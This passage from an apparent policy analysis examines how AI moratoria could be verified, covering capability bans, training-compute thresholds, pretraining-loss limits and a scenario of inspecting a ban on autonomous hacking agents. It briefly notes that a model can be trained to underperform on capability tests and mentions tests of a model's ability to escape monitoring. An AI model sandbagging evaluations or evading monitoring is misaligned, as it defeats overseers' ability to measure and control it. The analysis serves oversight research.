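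A ban on a capability, such as breaking into computer networks, covers a model whatever it is called. Inspectors then need a test for that capability, and a developer can train its model to do badly on it. Ansari points out that a modest model can do much more if it has access to tools or makes many attempts at a problem. The same model could pass the test alone and exceed the limit inside a customer's software.

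Legislators can ban a use without deciding which models are dangerous, as California did with chatbots in toys. When the use leaves no visible product, inspectors have to look at what people ask and what the model answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using classifiers to search all prompts and answers for forbidden research. It concludes that this would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant data centres, because inference needs few chips. Users can also describe a forbidden task as something else. Such searches would also intrude heavily on privacy, and Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications.

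### Thresholds of training computation

A threshold of training computation looks more objective, since it is a single number. But nobody can read that number off a finished model. A common approximation for the computation used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion. The two files are the same size, yet only the second model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵. An inspector who finds one of them on a server would need the developer's training records to know which it was.

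California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave new reasons to doubt that figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A moratorium with this threshold would have left those models in use.

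The threshold may still catch the largest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out that Fable and Mythos used more. But according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay among the leaders without exceeding 10²⁶ in any one run.

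Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said this would probably bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation and might affect it more than most other developers. David Sacks objected that the lower figure would burden small developers and give richer ones an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests the gap is much smaller for most of its models, though the objection about costs remains.

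A lower threshold would also become outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so cutting the threshold tenfold would delay the problem by about that long. A threshold of 10²⁵ would already miss DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

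OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan considers loss a good research tool but a poor limit. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, so a limit between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 only 137, because reinforcement learning had improved o3 in ways the loss does not measure. A developer can also make its loss look worse and lose almost nothing, since customers do not pay for a low loss.

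Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, including tests of its general capability and its ability to escape monitoring. A developer could lower the model's capability score only by selling a worse product or lying to the evaluators. Such tests also suit a deployment moratorium better than measuring loss or training computation, because inspectors can run them on the model that people are using.

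### One ban in three places

Suppose several governments ban autonomous hacking agents for six months. They define these as AI systems that find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks without a person approving each step. The ban covers every use of them, including tests of a company's own security.

An inspector can start with a publicly available service that sells AI agents. They set up an isolated practice network, open an account and ask the agent to break in. If the agent succeeds without asking for approval, the inspector has proved a violation, and the vendor can suspend that function for every customer the same day. If the agent refuses 100 times, the rule of three shows only that it complies with fewer than about 3% of such requests from that account and with that wording. The vendor's records could show whether other customers had a version with fewer restrictions.

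A bank might run a permitted model on its own eight-chip server. During the day, the model reviews the bank's software, which is legal. At night, engineers connect it to hacking tools and let it attack the bank's network. A power sensor would show inference both times, and there are no cloud records. A visiting inspector could find the tools and show that the bank was able to break the ban. To prove that it had, the inspector would need logs of the agent's actions or a statement from one of the few engineers who knew. If the bank had deleted the logs, the inspector could not tell a violation from an innocent gap in its records.

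Finally, someone downloaded a small open-weight model before the ban and now runs it at home with the same tools. The developer cannot recall the copy, and Ansari notes that nobody has a shared way to monitor a model on a private machine. The download site might have a record of the person's address, among many thousands of others, but not of what they did with the file. The inspector would probably learn of this agent only after an attack, and would then have to show that software rather than a person had carried it out.

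The inspector could therefore report with some confidence that the large public services had stopped, but could say much less about the bank and almost nothing about the downloaded copy. Ordinary customers mostly use the public services, while criminals have the best reason to move to a private copy. The ban could look successful in the inspector's report even if m, the share of harm that moves elsewhere, stayed high.
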